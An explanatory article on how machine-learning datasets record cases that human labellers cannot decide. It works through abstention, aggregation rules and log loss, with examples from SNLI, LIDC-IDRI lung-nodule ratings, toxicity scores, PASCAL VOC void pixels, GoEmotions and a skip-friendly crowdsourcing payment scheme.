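# Imitating human labelling decisions: how training handles the cases people cannot decide

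## What does a label record, and when is a human judgement undecidable?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to sort inputs into categories from examples that people have already sorted. The inputs may be photographs, X-rays or social media comments, and the categories come from a fixed list, such as "threat" and "not a threat". A person who assigns a category to an example is a labeller (also called an annotator or rater), and the category they enter is the example's label. Training adjusts the program, called a classifier or model, until its outputs fit the labels. Developers keep some labelled examples out of training as a test set and count how often the classifier's output matches the label.

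Several labellers often look at the same example, and their answers are then combined into one label, usually by majority vote. A more elaborate family of methods, which goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, assumes that every item has one hidden true label. These methods estimate how often each labeller errs, then use those error rates and the labellers' answers to infer the most likely true label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of disagreement between labellers, points out that methods with this assumption have to treat all disagreement as unreliability in the labellers and none of it as ambiguity in the item.

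People tend to call the resulting label "ground truth". Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reserve that term for the true value of what the label is supposed to capture, which may be unknown or contested. In their terms, a "gold label" is a stand-in for that value, often supplied by an expert, and a "silver label" is an aggregate of several labellers' answers. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They mainly object that teams treat agreement between labellers as evidence of correctness, although labellers can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. Three of the ten interviewees believed that some of their items were ambiguous but still needed a single gold label for each, because the next stage of the project required one. Accuracy on a test set built this way measures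 agreement with the recorded labels.

### The labeller as a function

A labeller can be written down as a function that takes an input and returns a label, but for people the function also needs an outcome for declining to choose. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) allows the responses 0, 1 and ⊥ to an input x, where ⊥ means that the labeller declines to choose (a labeller abstention). The response is random, with probabilities that depend on x, so the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which labellers gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

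Yan and colleagues assume that abstention becomes more likely as x nears the boundary between the two categories. In one of their examples, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the boundary is at 0.3, and the labeller abstains with probability 1 − √|x − 0.3|. This labeller always abstains at the boundary, nine times in ten at 0.31, and half the time at 0.55. A learning program that receives more and more abstentions can therefore infer that it is getting close to the boundary, and under the strictest of their conditions, their algorithm can find the boundary from the abstentions alone. The classifier it produces, however, may not itself output ⊥. Abstention can also cover a whole region of inputs. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) describes crowdsourcing in which each labeller can label only the part of the input domain that matches their expertise.

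### What log loss makes a model estimate

Most classifiers output a probability for each category, and training usually minimises log loss, also called cross-entropy. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded label.

If the labelling process gives an input label 1 with probability q, a model that predicts p for label 1 has an expected penalty of −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). The derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, and since the expression is convex, this is its minimum. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) discusses the class of "proper" losses with this property. The derivation does not depend on which label is true, because q is only the frequency with which the process writes down a 1.

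How far q can differ from the truth depends on the labellers' errors. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) shows that, with two categories, the estimated probability of label i equals (1 − e₀ − e₁) times its true probability, plus eᵢ, where eᵢ is the rate at which the other label turns into i. Suppose that 60% of comments with a certain wording are threats, that moderators miss 35% of threats and that they wrongly flag 5% of harmless comments. The model will estimate the probability of a threat as 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.41. If it has to choose one category, it will choose "harmless", even though a threat is more likely. For a wording that is always a threat, the same error rates give an estimate of 0.6 × 1 + 0.05 = 0.65, so the model will still choose the right label.

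In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) assume that labellers record each true label correctly more often than they replace it with any other particular label. Under that assumption, labelling errors can change which label is most likely only where the input leaves the true label uncertain.

Real models sometimes fail even to match the label frequencies. Błasiok and colleagues show that a model family that is too rigid can reach its lowest possible log loss and still give probabilities that don't match those frequencies. This can happen with plain logistic regression. Large networks have the opposite problem, too much flexibility. Feng and colleagues analyse a network that sees one label per input and trains until it has memorised them all. It ends up assigning all its probability to whichever label the one labeller happened to choose. When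 they gave the training procedure the exact labelling error rates to correct for, accuracy rose early and then fell back to the level of uncorrected training.

Undecided cases pose a more basic problem, because an ordinary list of categories does not include ⊥. If every labeller is unsure and half of them guess each way, q is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if half are certain that the comment is a threat and half are certain that it is not. Even a perfect estimate of q cannot distinguish these two situations.

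### Four sources of undecidability

An item is undecidable when a competent labeller, given the question and the information supplied, cannot justifiably assign exactly one label. (This is unrelated to undecidability in computability theory.) Items can be undecidable for at least four reasons.

The input may lack information the labeller needs. "Oh, that's just perfect" could be praise or sarcasm, and a labeller who has to judge from those words alone whether they are offensive cannot tell which. The label then records a judgement based on the context the labeller imagined. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which deals with toxic comments online, observes that raters in this position have to infer the missing context and may do so in different ways.

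A judgement may be undecidable because the category has no sharp boundary. For example, someone who knows that a village has exactly nine shops may still be unable to decide whether it has many. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses "many" as an example of a term whose meaning depends on parameters that the sentence doesn't specify. Yan and colleagues also model a labeller who hesitates near a boundary, but they assume that the boundary is exact and that the labeller has trouble seeing it.

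More than one label may be acceptable. A careful person asked whether a chatbot's long reply is "helpful" may find both yes and no reasonable, since the reply is thorough but tiresome. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call the set of all options that a rater considers reasonable the response set, which here is {yes, no}. A forced choice, which requires the rater to pick exactly one option, records only one member of that set. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) similarly argues that disagreement about sentences with two readings is a sign of coexisting interpretations, which a model ought to represent.

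A question may also have a right answer that the labeller is unable to work out. Xu and Jurgens cite an experiment in which untrained people did no better than chance at telling text by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, from text by humans. Each passage had an author, so there was a right answer. In a dataset, the participants' answers would look like any other labels.

Lack of ability overlaps with missing information, and in practice people find it hard to tell which they face. Missing information calls for a fuller item, while lack of ability calls for a better labeller or an instrument. In *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024), a study of disagreement in labelling the names of people, places and organisations in text, assessors had most difficulty deciding whether the text lacked context or the labeller lacked knowledge.

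The four sources also differ in whether a single true label exists. When the labeller lacks information or ability, there is usually a true label that they cannot determine. When the category is vague or several answers are acceptable, there may be no single true label, so it is odd to complain that the model learnt the labels instead of the truth.

### Errors and firm disagreement

A careless error does not make a judgement undecidable. A labeller who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is may mark that claim true in the morning and false later, when tired. Only "true" was justified, and the labeller could have given that label both times.

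People can disagree about an item that each of them can decide. For example, one labeller may always call "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does, and neither hesitates. Researchers call such differences human label variation when they are not mistakes. An item with several acceptable answers is different, because one person finds more than one label reasonable. People can also agree on an undecidable item if they all make the same guess.

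Counts of disagreement are therefore a poor guide to the number of undecidable items. *Different Tastes of Entities* traced disagreements to ambiguity of the text in 9.5% of cases in its English sample, 6.0% in Danish and 15.6% in Bavarian. Labellers' errors accounted for 10.5%, 41.5% and 67.2% respectively, and the third category was changes in the labelling guidelines. The three samples come from one task, but they show how much the mix of causes can vary.

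*Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes asking the same person twice to separate real differences of view from difficulty, ambiguity and error. This helps somewhat, since someone who repeats an answer probably holds a view. But a changed answer may come from carelessness or from an item that nobody could settle, and asking again does not show which. Harvey and colleagues recommend a more direct measure, which is to let labellers mark an item as impossible to label. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of managers who treated low agreement as labeller error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, which was unjust and did not improve the data if the items were undecidable.

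"Undecidable" is not a standard term in this field, and no established term covers all four sources. "Ambiguous" is the most common term and the least precise. Harvey and colleagues list five causes of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the labeller's identity. They use "ambiguity" when the instructions do not determine the answer and "impossibility" when the data do not. Impossibility in this sense is close to missing information. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task "indeterminate" when more than one rating may be correct. Labellers themselves reply "unsure" or "I don't know", which describes their state but not the reason for it.

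### Labelling as measurement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer the most systematic recent account of what goes into a label. They start from the measurement models of survey research. Someone whose true average is three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in the next; the answer is a true value plus an error. For labels they attach the true value to the item and split the error into parts:

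response = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

μⱼ is the true label of item j, βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the stable tendency of labeller i (expertise, strictness, bias), and σᵢⱼₜ is a temporary disturbance on occasion t, such as fatigue. Another function converts the sum, a latent quantity, into the probability of a correct label.

The assumption that all labellers are trying to report the same value μⱼ works for a digit or a species of bird. It does not work for offensiveness, because there may be no such value. For these cases, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where μⱼ is a shared reading of the item and δᵢⱼ is labeller i's stable departure from it. A labeller then makes an error when their label fails to express their own view.

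Chew and colleagues tested both definitions of error on a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each choice. Two months later, the same four judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. When error meant departing from the consensus, the odds of error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. When it meant rejecting one's own earlier explanation, the odds were lower on ambiguous items (an odds ratio of 0.68), and nearly all the variation was between labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a consensus truth does.

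The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Chew and colleagues counted an item as ambiguous if labellers had accepted more than one label for it, so a link between ambiguity and departures from consensus is unsurprising. As a separate diagnostic, they modelled who accepts whose explanations. If truths were individual, acceptance should vary far more between labellers, and between labeller–judge pairs, than between items. The estimated variance is 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairs, against 0.94 for items. The variance between judges is large (1.16), but some of it could come from differences in strictness. There were only four people, and Chew and colleagues call the diagnostic evidence toward human label variation, not proof of it. They also removed all "I don't know" responses before constructing the consensus labels, so the data they measured contained no ⊥.

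Undecidable items are also a problem for the second version, because it still assumes one truth per item for each labeller. Chew and colleagues give the example "Oh, that's just perfect" and record the personal truth as "uncertain". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether every rating reflects a settled judgement at all. It examines people's ratings of paired prompts on a 100-point scale. When someone rates two prompts with the same meaning more than 30 points apart, it infers that the person formed a preference on the spot from the wording. When someone rates the more harmful prompt as less harmful by over 15 points, it infers a "non-attitude", an answer with no coherent view behind it.

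Guerdan and colleagues' model allows for such cases because each answer comes from a response set, which can contain more than one label. Lapses of attention may distort the set, and a forced choice then makes the rater pick one label from it. Suppose that 40% of raters would accept only "toxic" for a comment, 20% only "not toxic" and 40% either. If there are no lapses, the recorded share of "toxic" can be anything from 40% to 80%, depending on how the raters who accept either label choose between them. A model trained with log loss on those answers will estimate the recorded share, so its estimate will also depend on how those raters choose.

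## How do datasets record the cases people could not decide?

The people who build a dataset choose how it records the cases labellers can't decide. They may give labellers no way to abstain. If they allow abstentions, they can discard the undecided items, count each abstention as one of the other answers, mark the items with a code that scoring ignores, or keep "can't tell" as a separate label.

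Suppose that ten labellers judge whether a comment is a threat. Three say yes, one says no and six say that they can't tell. The same ten opinions can enter the dataset in at least seven ways:

| What happens to the six undecided labellers | Recorded share of "yes" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| They may not abstain, so they guess | anything from 0.30 to 0.90 | depends on the guesses |
| The builders discard the item | none | none |
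| The builders drop the abstentions and keep the item | 3/4 = 0.75 | yes |
| Each abstention counts as a no | 3/10 = 0.30 | no |
| Each abstention counts as half a yes | (3 + 3)/10 = 0.60 | yes |
| The item gets a code that scoring ignores | none | none |
| "Can't tell" is a third class | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) for yes, no and can't tell | can't tell |

There is no arithmetical mistake in any of these rows. The figure 0.75 is the share of "yes" among people who decided, and 0.30 is the share among everyone who looked. The 0.60 is harder to defend, because it treats each undecided labeller as half convinced that the comment is a threat, and nothing the six said supports that. It is also the average result of a forced choice in which the six toss coins. (Developers who ask people to compare two chatbot replies face the same problem when someone calls it a tie.)

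### Forced choices in SNLI

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, contains about 570,000 pairs of English sentences. Crowd workers read photo captions and wrote new sentences that must be true if the caption is true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). For 56,951 of the pairs, four more workers each chose one of these three labels. If at least three of the five people, including the one who wrote the new sentence, chose the same label, it became the "gold label", which is a silver label in Harvey and colleagues' terms.

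All five people agreed on 58.3% of these pairs, according to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced SNLI. For 2.0%, or about 1,100 pairs, no label had three votes. MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied text, keeps such pairs in the file with a dash in place of the gold label. Its paper, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), tells users to leave these pairs out of standard evaluations. *Lost in Inference* (2024), which evaluates language models on both corpora, still excludes every pair without a gold label.

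The share of pairs lost, 2%, is a poor guide to how many were hard to decide, because a pair with three votes against two gets a gold label that looks exactly like a unanimous one. The labellers also had no way to abstain. The nearest option was "neutral", which means that the caption doesn't settle whether the second sentence is true. If the caption mentions a little girl running on the beach and the second sentence gives her age as two, "neutral" is correct, and a labeller can choose it with complete confidence. A labeller who can't decide whether "neutral" is the right answer still has to pick a label.

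Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, went back to 225 SNLI pairs whose original label was "neutral". Five people labelled each pair again, wrote a sentence to explain their choice and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The instructions asked them not to skip any. Most pairs kept a neutral majority, but 31 moved to entailment. The votes divided as follows:

| Votes for the three labels | Pairs | Mean confidence |
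|---|---|---|
| 5–0–0 | 105 | 5.39 |
| 4–1–0 | 68 | 4.94 |
| 3–2–0 | 39 | 4.67 |
| 3–1–1 | 9 | 4.82 |
| 2–2–1 | 4 | 4.75 |

Under SNLI's rule, only the last four pairs (1.8% of the total) would lack a gold label. Another 48 pairs would get one based on three votes.

Confidence fell a little on the divided pairs but stayed well above the middle of the scale. Riedler and colleagues take this as a sign that people can confidently hold competing readings, so many of these pairs would reflect firm disagreement rather than indecision. That seems right for the typical pair. However, labellers could express "can't tell" only through a low confidence score or a hesitant explanation, and an average over five people and dozens of pairs can hide a few such responses.

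The 31 changed labels are not an error rate for SNLI either, because Riedler and colleagues chose pairs that earlier labellers had divided evenly between the three labels when they saw the original photograph instead of the caption. The sample therefore has a high share of pairs that are sensitive to missing detail. Most of the 21 labellers were also not native English speakers.

If people choose "neutral" because the caption leaves something out, the photograph should often supply it. To test this, the same five people judged each pair again with the photograph in place of the caption. The majority label changed for 51.1% of the pairs, but people did not agree more overall. Disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85. For example, with the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five labellers were neutral on whether a hunter was posing with his dog. With the photograph, two stayed neutral,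 two chose contradiction because the man was plainly shooting and not posing, and one chose entailment. On the pairs where the pattern of disagreement shifted, people kept the same label for a different reason in 157 of 850 paired judgements.

Even when labellers can abstain, the finished dataset may not include their abstentions. Labellers for SciNLI, a similar corpus of sentence pairs from scientific papers, were told to answer "unclear" if the two sentences did not provide enough context. According to *SciNLI* (2022), about 5% of examples had no majority label and so got no gold label. The researchers then kept only the examples whose gold label matched the one a program had already assigned from linking phrases in the text, which left 6,904 of 8,044. The program assigned only the corpus's four classes, which did not include "unclear", so any example that most labellers called "unclear"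 was removed.

### Lung nodules with a rating of 3

The best-documented example of discarding is LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans. *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images* describes how four experienced radiologists read each scan alone, then read it again after seeing one another's marks, without having to reach a consensus. They rated how likely each of the larger nodules (small growths in the lung) was to be cancer. *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* gives the scale as running from 1, "Highly Unlikely for Cancer", to 5, "Highly Suspicious for Cancer", with 3 as "Indeterminate Likelihood".

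One radiologist may give a nodule a malignancy rating of 3 to mean that the risk is middling, and another to mean that the scan gives no basis for a judgement. In either case the nodule is or isn't malignant, and the radiologist lacks the information to tell which. A tissue sample could supply that information, but the dataset does not have one for every nodule.

Most researchers want two classes, so they have to decide what to do with nodules rated 3. In *Diagnose Like a Radiologist*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) took the median rating for each nodule. They counted 1,301 nodules with a median below 3 as benign and 644 with a median above 3 as malignant. They called the remaining 612, almost a quarter of the total, uncertain because their median was 3, and left them out, as earlier studies had done. Their accuracy of 95.36% therefore applies only to the other 1,945 nodules, and a hospital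 could not exclude uncertain cases in the same way before using the classifier.

The size of the uncertain group depends on the rule used to define it. *Lung and Pancreatic Tumor Characterization in the Deep Learning Era* (Hussein, Kandel and colleagues, 2018) starts with 1,340 nodules rated by at least three radiologists and excludes the 196 (15%) with a mean rating of 3. In *Computer-aided detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) system for lung cancer*, which draws on 420 of the scans, 323 of 1,109 nodules (29%) are of undetermined malignancy. One comparison in *Highly accurate model for prediction of lung nodule malignancy with CT scans* excludes nodules rated 2 or 3, and compares 250 nodules rated 1 with 270 rated 4 or 5.

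Recent studies still exclude nodules that radiologists found indeterminate. *Uncertainty-driven training for three-dimensional calibrated lung nodule classification* (Tripodi, De Rosis and Rezaeiravesh, 2026) left out nodules with a mean rating between 2.5 and 3.5 "to reduce label noise", and kept 809. "Noise" is an odd word for a radiologist's considered judgement that a scan is indeterminate. The study aims to make a classifier's probabilities more trustworthy, but its LIDC-IDRI test data lack the nodules on which doubt would be appropriate. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (Narayanan, 2026) treated each radiologist's rating as a separate example and removed ratings of 3, which left 3,918 ratings from 742 patients. Narayanan says this should not be read as improving clinical reliability, since real patients have indeterminate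 nodules.

These rules treat the same ratings differently. In a hypothetical example, four radiologists rate each of two nodules. Three rate the first one indeterminate and the fourth gives it a 2. For the second, two choose 2 and two choose 4, so nobody rates it indeterminate.

| Rule | Ratings 2, 3, 3, 3 | Ratings 2, 2, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: omit a median of 3 | omitted | omitted |
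| Hussein and colleagues: omit a mean of 3 | benign | omitted |
| Tripodi and colleagues: omit a mean between 2.5 and 3.5 | omitted | omitted |
| Narayanan: omit each rating of 3 | one low-risk example | two low-risk and two high-risk examples |

Hussein and colleagues' rule labels the nodule that most radiologists could not judge as benign, and discards the nodule that all of them could judge. The "uncertain" group in such studies therefore includes both nodules that radiologists could not judge and nodules on which they firmly disagreed. LIDC-IDRI still contains the original ratings, though, and some researchers have since trained models on the unsure nodules.

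### "Hard to say" in toxicity scores

Discarding an undecided item at least removes it visibly. If builders instead count an abstention as one of the other answers, the item stays in the dataset and looks like any other.

Labels for offensive comments often start out with an option for doubt. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) has language models label comments from news sites as "Not toxic", "Hard to say", "Toxic" or "Very toxic". *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) gives human raters the option "I'm not sure" in the same position, between "Toxic" and "Not toxic". The form defines this answer as meaning that the comment could be toxic depending on the context, so a rater who chooses it may believe that the comment is entirely harmless in one conversation and vicious in another. Coding the answer as 0.5, as its middle position invites people to do, would treat the comment as half toxic instead.

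Civil Comments, a large collection of comments from news sites, gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Descriptions of the dataset usually define the score as the fraction of labellers who chose one of the two toxic answers, though this is worth confirming in the dataset's own documentation. On that definition, a "hard to say" answer counts towards the total number of answers but not towards the toxic ones, so it has the same effect on the score as "not toxic".

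If the ten labellers from the start of this section had been judging whether a comment was toxic, with three saying yes, one saying no and six undecided, the comment would score 0.30. A comment that three people found toxic and seven found harmless would get the same score. A developer who counts scores of 0.5 and above as toxic would label both comments "not toxic", and the classifier would be trained on the first as a clear example of acceptable speech. If the score left out the undecided labellers, the first comment would score 0.75 and be labelled toxic. The developer could not tell from either score that most of the labellers were undecided.

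### Difficult objects and void pixels in PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC was a yearly competition in recognising objects in photographs, and researchers still use its data. People marked each object in an image and named its class, such as "chair" or "dog". The organisers added a "difficult" flag for objects that were impossible to recognise in isolation. These objects stayed in the annotation, but the evaluation ignored them so that nobody was penalised for getting them wrong.

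Someone did name each flagged object, usually with help from the rest of the scene, so the flag does not quite mean that people could not decide. The dataset keeps that name alongside the flag. The copy of the data distributed by TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, retains the flag for every object and also has two lists of classes for each image, one that includes the difficult objects and one that leaves them out. If the only chair in a photograph is a difficult one, the second list omits "chair", and a program that treats omitted classes as absent will count the photograph as definitely having no chair, even though the dataset contains a doubtful label for one.

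In another part of the competition, programs had to assign a class to every pixel. It is often unclear where an object ends, so the organisers gave some pixels the label "void". *The application of convolutional neural networks to semantic segmentation* describes these as borders five pixels wide, where a pixel may belong to the object or the background, together with difficult objects. Scoring used the overlap between a program's output and the human labels:

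score = true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective on the competition, explains that void pixels are excluded from this measure. Suppose a dog covers 900 pixels and has 100 void pixels around it. One program marks only the 900 and another marks all 1,000. Both score 1. If the labellers had been forced to choose a label for the border, the second program would have scored 900/1,000 = 0.9 if they chose "background", and the first would have scored 0.9 if they chose "dog".

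Leaving "void" areas out of the score suits a boundary that nobody can place exactly, because a program's guesses there don't affect its score. But a program also gets no credit for recognising that the border is unclear. Everyone who uses the data later has to know what the "void" code means, because a training program that isn't set up to handle it will learn "void" as if it were another kind of object.

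A code of this sort can also apply to only one of the questions about an item. Narayanan's model predicts a nodule's cancer risk and two features of its shape, spiky edges and a lobed outline. If a radiologist rated one of these features 3, meaning indeterminate, training ignored that rating but still used the same radiologist's rating of the cancer risk. An indeterminate cancer risk removed the whole example.

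### An abstention, a blank and a labeller who never looked

GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled with 27 emotions and "neutral", records abstention as a separate answer, "very unclear", which raters could choose instead of an emotion. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, also has a separate code for uncertain findings. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) found "very unclear" in 3,411 of the 211,225 individual GoEmotions records, or 1.6%. Some raters never used it, while one used it for about 12.6% of their texts. The raters did not all see the same texts, so differences between the texts may explain part of that range. The range is still a reason to keep track of who abstained, since "very unclear" is weaker evidence about a text when it comes from someone who uses it for one text in eight than from someone who rarely uses it.

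Öhman and colleagues also examined a dataset with unexplained gaps. Three research assistants read Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and could label each of its 1,677 passages with up to three of eight emotions or with "no emotion". Two entered an emotion for 1,593 and 1,369 passages. The third did so for only 184, and many of the remaining fields were blank.

A blank might mean that the assistant saw no emotion, couldn't decide, or stopped working carefully. If blanks are read as "none of these emotions", this assistant's agreement with the first of the other two is only 0.08 over the whole book, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Over just the 184 passages it labelled, agreement rises to 0.39. Öhman and colleagues decline to call the higher figure the corrected one because the other two assistants also agreed with each other more on those passages (0.49, against 0.38 overall).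 This assistant had apparently labelled passages that were easier to agree on, so the blanks carry some information about the text, but nobody can say how much.

They use three small sets of answers to show how this disappears from a summary. In the first set, one person chooses fear and anticipation, the next chooses fear, and the last chooses "no emotion". In the second, two people choose fear and one chooses anticipation. The third set is the same as the first except that the last person leaves the field blank. If a blank counts as a negative answer, all three sets give fear a share of 2/3 and anticipation a share of 1/3, and a majority vote returns "fear" every time. Leaving the blank out of the denominator changes the shares in the third set to 1 for fear and 1/2 for anticipation.

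A labeller may also have no recorded answer because they never saw the item. This is normal in a large crowdsourced project, where each person sees only a small part of the data, and it is not evidence about the item. In the example of the ten labellers, a file with three yeses, one no and six empty cells would look the same whether six people skipped the question or only four received it. Only a record of who saw each item can distinguish these cases.

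### What a later user can recover

If a later user knows that ten people answered and has one recorded figure from the first table, how much of the original three yeses, one no and six abstentions can they recover?

- From 0.75 with the abstentions dropped, there are two possibilities: three yeses and one no, or six yeses and two noes. If the dataset also gives the number of votes behind the figure, the user can recover all three counts.
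- From 0.30 with abstentions counted as no, the user knows that three people said yes. The other seven may include any number of abstentions from none to seven.
- From 0.60 with abstentions counted as half, there are five possible combinations. They range from two yeses, no noes and eight abstentions to six yeses, four noes and no abstentions.
- From (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) the user can recover the counts exactly, and can then calculate any of the other figures.

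When labellers must choose an answer, their labels don't show which cases they couldn't decide. Confidence ratings help a little, if the dataset's builders collected them. Otherwise, someone has to ask people again, with an option to abstain, to identify those cases.

Users can still work with discarded items if the dataset's builders only left them out of the analysis. They can look up the MultiNLI pairs marked with a dash and have them relabelled, or apply a different rule to the radiologists' ratings in LIDC-IDRI. If the builders deleted the items, users can't tell what sort of case is missing, and may not know that anything is. If the builders gave the items a special code, what users can recover depends on what else the dataset stores. PASCAL VOC keeps the class that someone chose for an object marked difficult, but it has no class for a void pixel on a border.

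Öhman and colleagues recommend that projects keep each labeller's original answers under a persistent anonymous identifier and mark missing answers differently from negative ones. Projects can include the combined label alongside these answers, so that anyone who disagrees with how it was calculated can calculate another. Keeping these records takes little effort when a project starts, but they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

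Even such a complete record leaves out the reason for an abstention, and the remedy depends on the reason. The form in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* partly records the reason with a separate checkbox for comments in a foreign language or otherwise incomprehensible. Later users can then distinguish a comment that the rater couldn't read from one whose meaning depended on the context.

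## Do the question and the answer options change what people can decide?

A labeller who has a "can't tell" option may use it for items they could have decided with a little more thought. Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer "no opinion" or "don't know" as an answer. Supporters say that without the option, people with no view on a trade treaty, for example, will make one up. Critics say that it lets people who do have a view skip the work of putting it into words. They call this satisficing, which means doing just enough to get past the question.

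These accounts lead to different predictions. If the option mainly removes guesses, the remaining answers should be better than answers collected without it. If it mainly lets people avoid effort, it should appeal most to those who are tired or find the questions hard, and the remaining answers should be no better. Krosnick and colleagues tested this with nine experiments in three household surveys in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002). The option appealed most to people with the least education. It was also more popular late in a survey and among people who put little effort into their answers. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time.

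The finding about education fits both accounts, since people with less schooling may also have fewer settled views on the subjects that pollsters choose. The effect of position in the survey is harder to explain with the supporters' account. People don't lose their opinions during an interview, so fatigue is the more likely cause unless the later questions were harder. The consistency result is the most direct evidence, because guesses should change from one interview to the next.

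Many survey researchers concluded from this that the option shrinks the sample without improving the answers. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) calls that view conventional wisdom and argues for reassessing it. The paper accepts that some respondents satisfice (settle for a good-enough answer), particularly on certain issues, but notes that the evidence comes from face-to-face and telephone interviews held around 1990.

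Labelling differs from these surveys in ways that could shift the result in either direction. People are the best authority on their own opinions, so a little thought will often produce an answer. But a radiologist can't work out what a scan doesn't show by thinking longer, so a forced answer there is a guess. On the other hand, crowd workers may label hundreds of items for a fixed fee each, and "can't tell" is often the fastest button to press, so they may choose it for items they could have decided.

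Even mild satisficing can make abstentions hard to interpret. Suppose a labeller sees 1,000 comments, of which 100 are undecidable. They abstain on 80 of those 100, and also on 90 of the 900 that they could have decided. The labeller is eight times as likely to abstain on an undecidable comment as on a decidable one, yet 90 of the 170 abstentions (53%) are on decidable comments, so a developer who treated every abstention as proof of an undecidable comment would be wrong more often than right. Removing the option to abstain would recover answers to those 90 comments, but it would also add 80 guesses that the developer could not tell apart from other labels.

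### Payment that makes skipping worthwhile

Crowd workers usually earn a fixed fee for each answer or a bonus for each correct one, so a guess can only help them. In *Double or Nothing* (2014), Shah and Zhou designed a payment scheme to discourage guessing. The requester, who pays for the labels, mixes in a few questions with known answers and bases the pay on those alone. The worker starts with a small sum. Skipping one of the scored questions leaves the sum unchanged, a right answer multiplies it by 1/T, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. T is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the requester chooses in advance.

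Suppose that the worker's sum stands at B and that they believe their best answer has probability p of being right. If they skip, they keep B. If they answer, they expect

p × B/T + (1 − p) × 0 = pB/T

This is more than B exactly when p is greater than T. B cancels out, so the decision is the same however much the worker has earned so far. Workers don't know which questions the requester will score, but this doesn't change the decision either, because their choice affects pay only on scored questions, where the calculation above applies. The best policy is therefore to answer whenever p exceeds T.

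For a yes-or-no question, T has to be above 0.5, because a worker's best guess is always at least 50% likely to be right. With T = 0.75, each right answer multiplies the sum by 4/3. A worker who starts with 27 cents and faces three scored questions would earn the following:

| Scored answers | Pay |
|---|---|
| Three right | 64 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 48 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 36 cents |
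| Three skipped | 27 cents |
| Any wrong | 0 |

Answering would cut a worker's expected pay by a fifth if they are 60% sure of the answer (0.6 × 4/3 = 0.8), but raise it by a fifth if they are 90% sure.

The harsh penalty follows from Shah and Zhou's "no free lunch" condition, which says that a worker whose attempted answers to the scored questions are all wrong should get nothing. Suppose there is one scored question, and let a, s and w be the pay for a right answer, a skip and a wrong answer. A worker with confidence of exactly T should be indifferent between answering and skipping, so Ta + (1 − T)w = s. The condition sets w to zero, which leaves a = s/T. Adding up separate payments of this kind for several questions would keep the threshold at T, but a worker who got one question wrong and skipped the others would still be paid for the skips, which breaks the condition. Shah and Zhou prove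 that multiplying is the only way to satisfy both the threshold and the condition.

They also tested the scheme in preliminary experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with more than 900 worker–task pairs. Error rates fell significantly at the same or lower cost. This supports the claim that the scheme produces cleaner labels, but it is weaker evidence that workers skipped at the intended threshold, because error rates would also fall if they skipped far too often.

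The derivation assumes that workers care only about their average pay. Many people would rather keep a small certain sum than risk it, so they might well skip questions even when their confidence is above T. If a worker values money by its square root, for instance, answering is worthwhile only when p√(B/T) > √B, which means p > √T. A requester who sets T at 0.75 would get answers only from workers who are at least 87% sure. The scheme could therefore add to the excessive skipping that the satisficing critics worried about, but because of risk aversion rather than satisficing.

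*Double or Nothing* also includes a version in which workers either skip a question or answer it with a confidence level from 1 to L. Each level l has two thresholds. S_l is the confidence at which a worker should prefer level l to skipping, if those were the only two choices, and T_l separates level l from the level below. No payment rule can make honest reporting the best choice unless T_l is higher than S_l for every level above the lowest.

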